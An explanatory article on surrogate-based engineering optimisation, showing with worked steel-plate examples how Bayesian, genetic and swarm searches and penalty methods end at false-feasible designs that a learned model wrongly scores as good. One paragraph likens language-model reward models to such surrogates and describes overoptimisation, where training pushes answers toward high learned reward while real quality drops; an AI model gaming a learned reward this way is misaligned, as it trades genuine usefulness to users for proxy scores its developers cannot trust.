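# Optimising against a learned surrogate with penalty constraints: how Bayesian, genetic and swarm methods find bad designs that the surrogate scores as good

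## Searching a learned model in place of an expensive test

Surrogate-based optimisation is a group of methods for finding good designs when testing a design is expensive. An engineer tests a few dozen or a few hundred designs, fits a statistical model to the results, and runs a search program on the model instead of the test. The model is called a surrogate, proxy, metamodel or response surface, and the simulation or experiment it imitates is called the true test. Engineers use the approach for aircraft, antennas, chemical reactors and electronic components. *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (Neufang, Pajak and colleagues, 2024) notes that the literature also calls it black-box, derivative-free or data-driven optimisation, among other names. The approach saves a great deal of computing, but it has a characteristic failure in which the search can finish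 at a design that the surrogate scores as excellent but that breaks a requirement in the true test.

### A plate with a stress limit

An engineer is designing a steel plate that carries a load inside a machine. The plate should be as thin as possible, to save weight, but the stress in the steel must not exceed 200 megapascals (MPa). The quantities the engineer can choose are the design variables. In the simplest case, the only variable is the thickness. A more realistic problem also includes the radius of a hole, the position of a rib and the choice of alloy. Each design is a list of values for these variables, written x.

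Every design variable has bounds, such as 2 to 12 millimetres for the plate's thickness. Martins and Ning show in *Engineering Design Optimization* that a program minimising weight with no lower bound on thickness will arrive at negative thicknesses, because the formula gives them negative weights. Bounds differ from constraints, such as a limit on stress, because the program sets the thickness directly and can always keep it within bounds, but can only find the stress by testing a proposed plate.

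The quantity to minimise is the objective, f(x), which for the plate is the thickness. A requirement on the outcome is a constraint, and the usual convention writes it as a function g(x) that is zero or negative when the design meets the requirement. For the plate, g(x) is the stress minus 200 MPa. The problem is then:

minimise f(x) over all x within the bounds, subject to g(x) ≤ 0

With several constraints g(x) is a list, and every entry has to be zero or less.

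A handbook formula gives the stress in a plain flat plate, but a plate with holes and ribs needs a finite-element simulation, which divides the part into thousands of small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics across them. Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, faced a similar problem when choosing three layer thicknesses and a ceramic for a power module, a component that switches current in electric vehicles. One simulation took about 2.9 hours, so a search needing 20,000 evaluations would have taken more than six years with simulations run one after another. Yeh instead simulated 60 designs, fitted surrogates to 48 of them and kept the other 12 to check the fit. A batch of 180 searches on the surrogates then took about twenty minutes of processor time on one core.

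The search on the surrogate solves a different problem, in which a hat marks each learned function:

minimise f̂(x) over all x within the bounds, subject to ĝ(x) ≤ 0

For the plate, only g needs a surrogate, because the thickness is known without simulation. This situation is common. Gramacy's textbook chapter *Optimization* describes a groundwater clean-up problem with a simple linear objective and constraints that require heavy simulation. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the general case of a known objective and a learned constraint.

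The "true test" can itself be inaccurate. Yeh's simulation missed the measured warpage of real modules by 15 to 34 per cent, depending on the stage of manufacture. A design can therefore pass the true test and still fail when built. This error is separate from the surrogate's own, and a surrogate that matched the simulation perfectly would reproduce it.

### Feasible, unsafe and false-feasible designs

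In an invented example, the simulated stress in a plate t millimetres thick is 5,000/t² MPa, and the limit is 200 MPa. The right answer is 5.0 mm, the thinnest plate that meets the limit. A surrogate fitted to a handful of simulations predicts 198 MPa at 4.8 mm, where the simulation would give 217 MPa. The surrogate's constraint value at 4.8 mm is therefore −2, while the true value is +17. A search on the surrogate ranks the 4.8 mm plate above the 5.0 mm plate because it is thinner and appears to meet the limit.

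A design is feasible if it meets every constraint in the true test. The 4.8 mm plate is infeasible. It is also false-feasible, meaning that the surrogate predicts it to be feasible (ĝ(x) ≤ 0) but it fails the true test (g(x) > 0). It is unsafe as well, because the constraint it breaks guards against harm. Many infeasible designs are safe. In experiments by Thind and colleagues, one surrogate accepted operating points at which a chemical reactor fell short of its required production, which costs money. Another accepted pipe designs that left a junction of a water network below its minimum pressure. Such a design is unsafe if that minimum protects the supply to fire hydrants.

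When there are several constraints, *Parallel Surrogate-assisted Optimization Using Mesh Adaptive Direct Search* (2021) counts a design as predicted feasible if the largest predicted constraint value is zero or less. It adds that the design is more likely to pass the further that value is below zero. The 4.8 mm plate had a value of −2, which left very little margin.

Surrogates also make the opposite mistake of ruling out designs that would have passed. *Upper Trust Bound Feasibility Criterion for Mixed Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) illustrates this with a standard test problem whose feasible designs lie in three separate patches. The first surrogate predicted only one patch to be feasible. A search confined to the predicted feasible region would miss the best design, which was in one of the other two. The engineer ends up with a plate that is heavier than necessary but doesn't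 break. This difference in consequences matters when deciding whether to make a surrogate more cautious, because a more cautious surrogate accepts fewer infeasible designs but misses more feasible ones.

### Frozen and updated surrogates

An engineer can use a surrogate in two ways, and many comparisons of optimisers depend on which use people have in mind.

The surrogate may be frozen, meaning that the engineer fits it once to past results and the optimiser searches it without any new true tests. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the task as taking N designs with their measured values and returning one design or a small batch for a final evaluation. The surrogate is still frozen in this case, because the result of the final evaluation comes too late to correct the search. Engineers may work this way because new tests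 are expensive, slow or risky. In some settings new tests are impossible. *Large Language Model as Meta-Surrogate for Data-Driven Many-Task Optimization* (2025) gives the examples of trauma systems and blast furnaces, where nobody can try out thousands of candidate settings while a program searches. Engineers may also want to fit the surrogate once and reuse it for many objectives as prices and demands change, which is the case Thind and colleagues consider.

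Alternatively, the surrogate may be updated. Forrester and Keane (2009), in *Recent advances in surrogate-based optimization*, set out the loop in five steps:

1. Choose the design variables.
2. Run the true test on an initial sample of designs.
3. Fit a surrogate to the results.
4. Search the surrogate for new designs worth testing.
5. Run the true test on those designs, add the results to the data, and return to step 3 while the budget lasts.

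Step 5 is known as infill. If the search lands on the 4.8 mm plate, the simulation returns 217 MPa, the refitted surrogate no longer predicts 198 there, and the next search goes somewhere else. Forrester and Keane hold that a search cannot count as global without this kind of updating, however thorough the optimiser, because an error in the surrogate may be hiding the best design. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, call search without updating offline and search with updating online, and treat offline search as the special case of online search with no budget for new tests.

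In the first round, Yeh searched frozen surrogates and then simulated 13 of the selected designs to check the predictions. Predicted warpage was within 1.1 per cent of the simulated values, but for the designs with the lowest predicted ceramic stress, the stress predictions were about 26 per cent too low. Yeh added the 13 results to the training data, refitted the surrogates and searched again. The error at the new lowest-stress designs fell to about 10 per cent and stayed there after a third round. Stress was an objective in this study, so the errors led to designs with higher stress than predicted rather than infeasible designs. With a stress limit of, say, 11 MPa, the best design of the first round would have been false-feasible, with roughly 9.6 MPa predicted and 13.0 MPa simulated. Yeh treats the stress results as only indicative, because a finer simulation mesh changed some stress values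 by up to 16 per cent.

In the first round, a swarm method and a genetic algorithm searched the same frozen surrogates, and at their lowest-stress designs the predictions were too low by 26.3 and 26.0 per cent. Such similar errors are to be expected, because optimisers that search the same frozen surrogate well end at much the same place, whether or not the surrogate is accurate there. When the surrogate is updated, the choice of optimiser also influences which designs get a true test, and therefore what the surrogate is fitted to next.

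### Three families of optimiser

Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate that predicts the result for each untested design and measures how uncertain that prediction is. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the tested designs. *Introduction to Optimization with Surrogates*, a set of lecture slides by the Structural & Multidisciplinary Optimization Group, explains that a rule called the acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the design with the best score gets the next true test.

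Genetic algorithms keep a population of designs, drop the worse ones, and make new designs by mixing the survivors' values and changing some of those values at random. Evolution strategies are similar, but they rely mainly on random changes and adjust the size of those changes during the search.

Particle swarm optimisation moves a set of designs, called particles, through the space of possible designs. At each step, it adjusts each particle's velocity towards both the best design that particle has found and the best design the whole swarm has found.

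Of the three families, only Bayesian optimisation includes a surrogate by definition, and it ordinarily updates the surrogate after every test or batch of tests. Neufang and colleagues class particle swarms among the direct methods, which use tested points to choose the next point without building a model. An engineer can run them on the test itself if it can be repeated often enough. Adding a surrogate to a genetic algorithm or particle swarm is a separate decision, and Han and colleagues list both as alternative search methods for the same framework, with the surrogate frozen or updated.

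Bayesian optimisation can also search a frozen surrogate, and Qian and colleagues list this as an option. It then calls the frozen model instead of running the true test, so its Gaussian process is a surrogate of a surrogate. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates reflect its likely error in predicting the frozen model's output, not the frozen model's error in predicting the true test result. A comparison between Bayesian optimisation with new true tests and a genetic algorithm on a frozen surrogate therefore mostly shows the effect of running new tests rather than the effect of the search algorithm.

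### A failed trial and a failed design

Testing an infeasible design during the search is usually less serious than ending the search with one. If a simulated plate breaks, the engineer loses a few hours of computing but gains a data point close to the limit, where the surrogate most needs to be right. Gramacy's chapter makes the case for such trials. A single test in the middle of a forbidden region between two permitted ones may be nearly as useful as two tests at its edges, and some methods do better when they approach the permitted region from outside. The argument is weaker when the true test is a physical experiment, because the trial itself can injure someone or wreck the equipment.

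The failure that matters most is ending the search with an infeasible design. When the surrogate is updated during the search, the search leaves a record of designs with true results. Gramacy's chapter recommends reporting the best feasible design on that record, because the point where the search stopped may well be infeasible. A search on a frozen surrogate adds no true results, so its final design rests on a prediction until somebody tests it. If that design fails the test, the engineer can fall back only on the best feasible design in the original data.

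The surrogate's average accuracy is a poor guide to how often the optimiser will find bad designs that the surrogate scores as good. Thind and colleagues added a safety margin to a learned constraint, wide enough to cover the surrogate's error at about 90 per cent of randomly chosen inputs, but it covered the error at as few as 17 per cent of the designs the optimiser returned. *HFORD* (2026) describes optimised designs for millimetre-wave chip components that miss their target in simulation even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out data.

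### Reward models

The same substitution occurs in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to score a language model's answers. Typically, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers fit the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then train the language model towards high-scoring answers, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the top score. Here the answer is the design, the judgement is the true test, and the reward model is a surrogate that predicts the judgement without consulting the judge each time. The objective f(x) is the reward with its sign reversed. Pushing the learned reward too far can make the answers worse, which is called overoptimisation. Engineers were replacing human judges with models well before there were chatbots. *A Comprehensive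 Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) describes genetic searches in art design and music composition in which a person had to rate every candidate. Because people tire quickly, researchers fitted a model to their opinions and used it to rate the candidates instead. The survey cites two works for this and also lists both among searches that used a frozen surrogate, meaning that they never went back to the original judge.

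## Why a search ends where the surrogate is wrong

An accurate surrogate can be badly wrong about the design that a search returns, and the main reasons don't depend on whether the search is Bayesian, genetic or a swarm. One of them would apply even if an engineer listed some designs, scored each with the surrogate and took the top one.

### Choosing the best score favours flattering errors

Suppose the list has n designs, all with the same true score v, where higher is better. (The signs are reversed for a quantity to be minimised, such as weight.) The surrogate predicts v + eᵢ for design i. The errors eᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, so the surrogate has no bias for or against any design. Because the true scores are equal, the design with the highest prediction is the one with the largest error, and an engineer who chooses it expects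 v plus that error but gets v.

The chance that a single error is below z times s is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all n errors are below it is Φ(z)ⁿ. With 100 designs and z = 2 this is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, so nine times out of ten the surrogate overrates the winner by more than 2s. Differentiating Φ(z)ⁿ gives the distribution of the largest error, and its mean is the expected overrating:

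expected overrating = s × ∫ z · n · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(z) dz

φ is the normal density, or bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the distribution and reproduces published values for up to ten options. The values below for more than ten options follow from the same formula.

| Designs compared (n) | Expected overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
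| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 20,000 | 4.0s |

The overrating grows slowly and never exceeds s√(2 ln n). Going from 100 designs to 20,000, the number of evaluations in Yeh's power-module example, adds only 1.5s. But most of the overrating comes early, and choosing among just ten designs produces an error that would be unusual for a single design.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the effect's name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler on decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Ben-Haim's notes prove the effect for any set of unbiased predictions, without assuming equal options, normal errors or independence. The proof compares the design with the highest prediction, W, with the design that is truly best, B. W's prediction is at least as high as B's and its true score is no higher,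 so W's error, the prediction minus the truth, is at least as large as B's. B is the same design whatever the surrogate predicts, so its error averages zero, and W's average error must be at least zero.

If the designs really are equally good, the engineer is disappointed but loses nothing by the choice. With a constraint, the search can choose a design that fails. For example, suppose a group of plates each have a true stress of 212 MPa, the limit is 200 MPa, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5 MPa. Each plate appears to pass only if its error is −12 MPa or lower, which has a probability of 0.8 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plate appears to pass is 56 per cent among 100 plates and almost 100 per cent among 20,000. If at least one does, and these plates are thinner than every plate that truly passes, a search for the thinnest plate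 that appears to pass will return one of them.

### Close contests and shared errors

The expected overrating is largest when the designs are equally good. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true scores are evenly spaced. When the spacing is zero, the expected overrating is 0.85s. At a spacing of s it falls to 0.54s, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At 2s it is 0.21s, with the best option picked 92 per cent of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22s and 0.05s for the last two cases because of a simulation error, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce those figures.

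Engineering searches often end by comparing many designs whose true scores are almost tied, because a smooth function barely changes near an optimum in the interior of the design space.

On the other hand, these designs tend to share their errors, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler's example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has two equally good options, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high three times in four, and on average it is too high by half the fixed amount. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. If they are always opposite, the overestimated option always wins, and its estimate is too high by the full amount every time.

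Suppose the errors of n designs all have the same positive correlation ρ with each other. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all the designs and a part specific to that design, and the specific part has a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). The common part shifts every prediction equally, so it does not affect which design is selected, and the expected overrating is the figure in the table times √(1 − ρ). With 100 designs and ρ = 0.9, the expected overrating falls from 2.5s to 0.8s.

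A real surrogate's errors are similar for neighbouring designs and less similar for distant ones. If it underestimates the stress at 4.8 mm by 19 MPa, it will underestimate the stress at 4.79 mm by about as much. A search that evaluates 20,000 designs therefore does not draw 20,000 independent errors, and 4s is too high for a problem with few variables. The effective number of independent errors is roughly the number of regions whose errors vary independently, which rises steeply with the number of variables. If each variable's range splits into four stretches, one variable gives four regions and ten variables give about a million.

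An error that is the same for every design can still change which designs appear to meet a constraint. A surrogate that underestimates stress by 10 MPa everywhere ranks all the plates correctly by stress, but it passes every plate that is up to 10 MPa over the limit.

### Correcting the predictions before choosing

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule. Before seeing any estimates, the decision-maker chooses a probability distribution for the true scores, called a prior. Combining this prior with the estimates pulls extreme estimates back towards the typical score. If the true scores have mean m and standard deviation t, and the estimation errors have standard deviation s, the corrected score is m plus a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the distance from m to the estimate. If the designs are equally good, t is zero, so every corrected score is m and the overrating disappears.

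The correction works more generally because the corrected score is the average true score given the data. This remains true for the winning design, since the data alone determine which design wins. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions.

A Gaussian process automatically pulls its predictions towards an average as the distance from tested designs grows, which helps correct an overly good prediction for the winning design. The strength of this correction depends on an assumption about how sharply the true function varies, which engineers usually estimate from the same few tests. If the function varies more sharply than those tests suggest, the correction is too weak and the winner's prediction is still too good.

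### Accuracy on random designs and accuracy where the search goes

The calculations so far used the same typical error for every design. A surrogate is usually less accurate far from tested designs, so selection favours designs in sparsely tested regions. Suppose that 100 designs are equally good, with 90 in a well-tested region where errors have a standard deviation of 1 and ten in a sparsely tested region where it is 3. If the errors are independent, the largest error in a design's favour averages about 2.5 among the 90 and 4.6 among the ten. The design with the best predicted score comes from the sparsely tested region about nine times in ten.

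The usual check on a surrogate can miss a region where it is badly wrong. Engineers hold back some of the simulated designs, fit the surrogate to the rest and measure its average error on the held-out designs. These come from the same sampling plan as the training data, so they cover the same places. A surrogate could be off by 1 per cent everywhere except in a region containing one design in a thousand, where it is off by 50 per cent. Its average error would be 1.05 per cent, and a check on 200 random designs would have an 82 per cent chance of missing the region. If the error makes designs there look better than they are, a good optimiser will probably find them.

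Optimisation also tends to push designs towards the edges of the design space, where data are scarce. Minimising weight, for example, drives thicknesses to their lower bounds, and in Yeh's power-module study the large stress errors were at designs on the bounds. With ten variables, only about one random design in ten million has every variable in the top or bottom tenth of its range, so even a million random training designs would probably not include one. The safety margin that Thind and colleagues tested held far less often at returned designs than at random inputs, which shows how large the combined effect of selection and this shift towards the edges can be.

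In *HFORD*, the designer of an on-chip inductor or transformer wants a layout whose electrical response matches a target ȳ, and a function J measures the mismatch. The optimiser finds a layout x̂ for which the surrogate f̂ predicts a mismatch, J(f̂(x̂), ȳ), close to zero. An electromagnetic simulation f of the same layout gives a mismatch, J(f(x̂), ȳ), far above zero, although the surrogate was accurate on held-out data. *HFORD* calls this an "optimization illusion" and attributes it to searching outside the training support, especially near the limits of achievable performance. The paper describes the illusion in its problem statement, with a formula and a sketch, which is evidence that designers meet the problem but doesn't measure how often.

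Spreading the training layouts evenly over the possible geometries doesn't fill this gap, because performance depends on geometry in a strongly nonlinear way. The layouts' responses cluster around common values and leave the extremes nearly empty. *HFORD* therefore chooses half of its training layouts because their predicted performance differs from that of the layouts already simulated. It also includes a sketch of how an error can look plausible. The predicted and simulated curves of an inductor's quality factor, which is higher when the inductor loses less energy, have similar shapes across the frequency range, but the simulated peak is displaced just enough to miss the target. A surrogate that generates whole response curves can also produce a smooth curve that no physical layout could achieve.

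A search that stays close to the training data can avoid most of this. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to generate laser pulses that would produce requested results in a fusion experiment. The researchers scored its pulses with a frozen surrogate that they had fitted to a million simulations, with an average error of 1.4 per cent. An untrained generator can produce pulses unlike any in the data, so they first trained it only to reproduce known pulses and added the surrogate's score later.

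The pulses from the two best generators missed the requested results by 1.7 and 1.9 per cent according to the surrogate, and by 2.0 and 2.1 per cent according to the true simulator. Training with the surrogate's score clearly helped, since the same two generators trained without it missed by 3.9 and 4.5 per cent on the surrogate's measure. But this task was easier than searching for an optimum. The requested results came from existing simulations, so a pulse that achieved each one already existed, and the generator never had to improve on the pulses in the data.

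### Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging N stress measurements from a test rig divides the standard deviation of their random error by √N, but averaging repeated predictions from a surrogate does not reduce its error. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, explain that once the engineer has fitted the surrogate, its error at each design is fixed, and the errors do not average to zero. Running the surrogate on the 4.8 mm plate a hundred times gives 198 MPa every time, while the simulation gives 217 MPa.

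Noise is also less of a problem for a genetic algorithm or evolution strategy with a large population. As Jin and Branke describe, promising regions fill up with similar designs, and a lucky reading for one is likely to offset an unlucky reading for another. This implicit averaging does little against surrogate error, because the errors for neighbouring designs are mostly in the same direction.

A surrogate's errors are systematic, which is consistent with the earlier assumption of unbiased errors because that calculation averages over all the surrogates an engineer might have fitted to different samples of designs. The engineer has only one of these surrogates, and its errors are fixed before the search begins. A more thorough search is more likely to find the design for which the score and the error in its favour are together highest. Jin and Branke suggest using the true test for some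 evaluations, which requires deciding how to divide the effort between fast, inaccurate evaluations and slow, accurate ones.

### False optima

An error can also give the surrogate a peak or valley that the true function lacks. In a survey, Jin calls this a false optimum. In Jin's example, a curve fitted to a few tested points has a minimum where the original curve has none. Jin considers it very likely that an evolutionary search using only a surrogate will end at a false optimum, because limited training samples, badly distributed over a space with many dimensions, make it very hard to fit a surrogate that is right everywhere.

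Yaochu Jin, Markus Olhofer and Bernhard Sendhoff identified the problem in experiments published from 2000 onwards. They ran an evolution strategy on benchmark problems and used an approximate model to score the designs. In their fuller account (2002), which covers two benchmarks, they found that the search converges to the wrong answer if the model has false optima.

The patent application *Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002) attributes misleading surrogates to a shortage of training data, which is most severe when there are many design variables. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a neural network replaced an NK landscape, an artificial problem with adjustable ruggedness. Every 50 generations, the experimenter tested the population's best design on the true landscape, substituted it for the lowest-scoring design in the training data, and retrained the network.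 When the landscape was complex, the network still misled the search.

Jin and Rasheed (2005), in the tutorial slides *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, report how many true tests one such search needed on the 12-variable Ackley function, a standard benchmark with a single lowest point among many shallower dips. In each generation, the evolution strategy produced 12 new designs from three parents and kept the best three as the next parents. Some of the 12 received a true test, a practice called evolution control, and the surrogate scored the others. Over ten runs, testing the designs with the best predictions worked better than testing designs at random, the approach that the slides credit to the 2000 paper. Even so, about half the designs in each generation needed a true test to make sure that the search converged correctly.

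## How a penalty acts on a wrong prediction

In their basic form, genetic algorithms and particle swarms minimise a single number and have no means of handling constraints. The commonest remedy is a penalty, an idea that Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, traces to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s. The search program adds a charge to the objective of every design that breaks a constraint, and then minimises the total, known as the penalised objective. The simplest version is the static penalty:

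J(x) = f(x) + r · max(0, g(x))

Here r is a fixed positive weight, and max(0, g(x)) is the violation, which is zero for a design that meets the constraint. With several constraints, the charges add up, and each can have its own weight. If the engineer has only a learned constraint, the search minimises this instead:

Ĵ(x) = f(x) + r · max(0, ĝ(x))

The charge now depends on the predicted violation, so a design that breaks the limit pays nothing if the surrogate predicts that it passes.

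### A plate worked in full

This example uses an invented plate with simpler numbers than the earlier one. Its thickness, x, can be between 2 and 12 mm, and the aim is to minimise x. The true stress is 100/x MPa and the limit is 20 MPa, so the best plate is 5 mm thick.

The engineer doesn't know the formula and tests plates of 6, 8 and 10 mm, which have stresses of 16.7, 12.5 and 10 MPa. The straight line that best fits these results is:

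predicted stress = 26.39 − 1.667x

The line is within 0.6 MPa of all three tests, but its slope is constant, while the true stress rises more and more steeply as the plate gets thinner. The line reaches the 20 MPa limit at x = 3.83, where the true stress is 26.1 MPa, about 30 per cent over the limit. Every plate from 3.83 mm up to 5 mm is therefore false-feasible.

The penalised objective on this surrogate is Ĵ(x) = x + r · max(0, 6.39 − 1.667x). For plates 3.83 mm or thicker, the penalty is zero and Ĵ is just the thickness. Below 3.83 mm, each millimetre removed reduces the thickness term by 1 and increases the penalty by 1.667r, so thinning the plate further lowers Ĵ only if r is below 0.6.

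| Weight r | Plate found on the surrogate | Predicted stress (MPa) | True stress (MPa) | Plate found on the true test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 mm | 23.1 | 50 | 4.47 mm |
| 0.4 | 2 mm | 23.1 | 50 | 5 mm |
| 1 | 3.83 mm | 20 | 26.1 | 5 mm |
| 100 | 3.83 mm | 20 | 26.1 | 5 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 3.83 mm | 20 | 26.1 | 5 mm |

If the surrogate predicts that a design is feasible, the penalty weight multiplies a predicted violation of zero, so Ĵ equals f whether the weight is 1 or a million. This holds for any surrogate and any number of variables. A heavier weight worsens only the scores of designs predicted to be infeasible, so a design wrongly predicted to be feasible keeps its place in the ranking or moves up.

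A penalty weight below 0.6 fails for a different reason. The penalty is then smaller than the saving from a thinner plate, so the search runs to the 2 mm bound even though the surrogate correctly predicts a violation there. The engineer can spot this failure without a new test because the predicted stress is over the limit, whereas the problem with the 3.83 mm plate shows up only in a test.

*Network Cascade Vulnerability using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the general rule for a penalty of this form. Solutions of the constrained problem also solve the penalised one if the weight exceeds the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best objective value improves as the limit is relaxed. On the true stress curve, an extra megapascal allows a plate about 0.25 mm thinner, so the multiplier is 0.25. On the fitted line it is 0.6. A weight of 0.4 would therefore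 be large enough for a search on the simulation but too small for the same search on the surrogate.

If the penalty started at a predicted stress of 18.06 MPa instead of 20 MPa, the search would stop at 5 mm. But to choose that limit, the engineer would need to know how wrong the surrogate is at 5 mm, and they have not tested a design at that value.

The penalty also adds no safety margin. A search for the thinnest plate ends where the predicted stress equals the limit, and Coello Coello notes that many problems have their best design on the boundary of the feasible region. If the surrogate's error at such a design is equally likely to be in either direction, the design has an even chance of failing. If three constraints are at their limits and their errors are independent, only one design in eight passes all three. The selection effects described earlier make failure more likely still.

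### Other rules for handling a violation

Engineers have devised many alternatives to a fixed penalty weight, mostly because a good weight is hard to find. These alternatives differ in how they treat a design slightly over the limit, such as a 3.77 mm plate with a predicted stress of 20.1 MPa. This plate is 0.06 mm thinner than the 3.83 mm plate, but a static penalty with r = 1 adds 0.1, more than the 0.06 saved, so the thicker plate ranks higher.

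Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011), in *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization*, give a general penalty formula that squares each violation. With r = 1, the penalty on the 3.77 mm plate falls to 0.01, so that plate scores better than the 3.83 mm one. The squared penalty is almost flat near the limit, so the search always ends slightly over it, here at 3.65 mm with a predicted stress of 20.3 MPa. A larger weight moves the result towards 3.83 mm, not 5 mm.

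A **death penalty** discards every infeasible design or gives it the worst possible score, so it treats the 3.77 mm plate no better than the 2 mm plate. Coello Coello considers this workable only when the feasible designs form a convex region that takes up a reasonably large part of the design space. If the first population contains no feasible design, all the scores are equal and give the search no direction. Although this is the harshest penalty, a search on the surrogate still returns the 3.83 mm plate, because its predicted violation is zero.

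Some penalties make the score jump at the limit without discarding the design. *Data-Driven Differential Evolution in Tire Industry Extrusion* (2025) uses a relative of the genetic algorithm to search for settings for making tyre parts. It multiplies the predicted objective of an infeasible design by 5(g + 1)^(g + 1), where g is the constraint value predicted by a second surrogate, so even a tiny predicted violation makes the score five times worse.

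**Dynamic penalties** grow in weight from one generation to the next, so that the search can cross infeasible regions early but has to settle in a feasible one later. Coello Coello describes a scheme by Joines and Houck that multiplies the total violation by (0.5t)^α in generation t, with α equal to 1 or 2. With α = 1, the weight is 0.5 in the first generation and 1 in the second. On the fitted line, the 2 mm plate scores best in the first generation and the 3.83 mm plate scores best from then on. *Multi-fidelity Constrained Optimization for Stochastic Black Box Simulators* (2023) also starts with a small weight and raises it gradually, which makes the result less dependent on the initial choice. Such schedules can fail even with the true constraint. Coello Coello cites tests in which the Joines and Houck scheme usually ended at an infeasible design or at a feasible one far from the best.

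**Adaptive penalties** adjust the weight according to how the search is going. In a method by Bean and Hadj-Alouane, which Coello Coello also describes, the program lowers the weight if the best design was feasible in each of the last k generations and raises it if the best design was infeasible in all of them. This can go wrong on a surrogate. If the best plates in the last k generations were all at 3.83 mm or just above, the program counts them as feasible and lowers the weight, although the true stress in each is about 30 per cent over the limit.

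**The augmented Lagrangian.** This method combines a linear charge with a squared one and adjusts both. For one constraint, Gramacy, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling an Augmented Lagrangian for Blackbox Constrained Optimization*, write it as:

L(x) = f(x) + λ · g(x) + (1/2ρ) · max(0, g(x))²

λ is an estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. A smaller ρ means a heavier squared charge. The linear term also gives a credit to designs with room to spare, since g is negative for them. The method repeats three steps:

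1. Find the design that minimises L for the current λ and ρ.
2. Add g(x)/ρ at that design to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
3. Halve ρ if the design is infeasible.

Gramacy and colleagues start with λ = 0 and ρ = 1/2. On the fitted line, the first round ends at 3.65 mm with a predicted violation of 0.3, so λ becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This is the smallest weight at which thinning the plate below 3.83 mm no longer lowers the penalised objective. In the next round all plates from 3.83 mm upwards tie, because the objective and the fitted constraint are both straight lines, and the engineer would take the thinnest. The method has found the right weight for the fitted constraint by itself, but that constraint is wrong. Gramacy and colleagues avoid this problem by running the simulator during the search, so that the update uses true constraint values.

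**Feasibility rules.** Kalyanmoy Deb's rules do without a weight. The program compares two designs at a time:

1. A feasible design beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible designs, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two infeasible designs, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

Equivalently, a feasible design scores f(x) and an infeasible one scores f_worst + Σ max(0, gᵢ(x)), where f_worst is the objective of the worst feasible design in the population. Deb rescales the constraints first so that one measured in large units doesn't dominate the sum. The 3.77 mm plate now loses even to a 12 mm plate, but on the surrogate the 3.83 mm plate still beats the 5 mm plate, by the second rule. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that the rules are popular with both genetic and swarm methods but often make a population settle too early, and they stress that it is useful to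 keep some designs just outside the limit.

### Designs wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected

A design is false-infeasible when the surrogate wrongly predicts that it breaks the constraint. Suppose the engineer's original sample had also included a 4 mm plate, with a stress of 25 MPa. The best straight line through the four results is 33.25 − 2.458x. It predicts 20.96 MPa for the best plate, at 5 mm, which is over the 20 MPa limit. A search with a heavy enough penalty therefore rejects that plate and returns one of 5.39 mm, where the line reaches 20 MPa. The 5.39 mm plate has a true stress of 18.6 MPa, so it is safe but about 8 per cent thicker than necessary.

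A true test of the final design is likely to expose a false-feasible error, because the search favours designs that the surrogate scores as good. A false-infeasible error is harder to detect, because the search avoids those designs, so nobody tests them and no result contradicts the surrogate. In the plate example, the true stress of 18.6 MPa at least suggests that a thinner plate would do. But if the surrogate had wrongly ruled out a separate feasible region, like those in the earlier test problem with three feasible patches, the final design would pass its test and the engineer would have no reason to suspect that a better one exists.

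Making the penalty heavier doesn't remove false-feasible designs, and it makes false-infeasible ones harder to recover. With a moderate weight, a design with a small predicted violation and a very good objective can stay in the population and perhaps get a true test. A very heavy weight eliminates it at once. Coello Coello's survey describes the same problem with true constraints, where a large penalty discourages a search from crossing the infeasible region between two feasible ones. The survey recommends keeping the penalty just above the level at which infeasible designs start to win, but this is hard to do when the exact boundary is unknown. Bayesian optimisation can instead weight a design's expected gain by its predicted probability of being feasible.

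### One surrogate for the sum or one for each constraint

So far the surrogate has predicted the stress, and the program has calculated the penalty from that prediction. An engineer can instead calculate the penalised objective for every tested design, then fit a single surrogate to the totals. This is convenient because any optimiser for unconstrained problems can search that surrogate, but it loses information.

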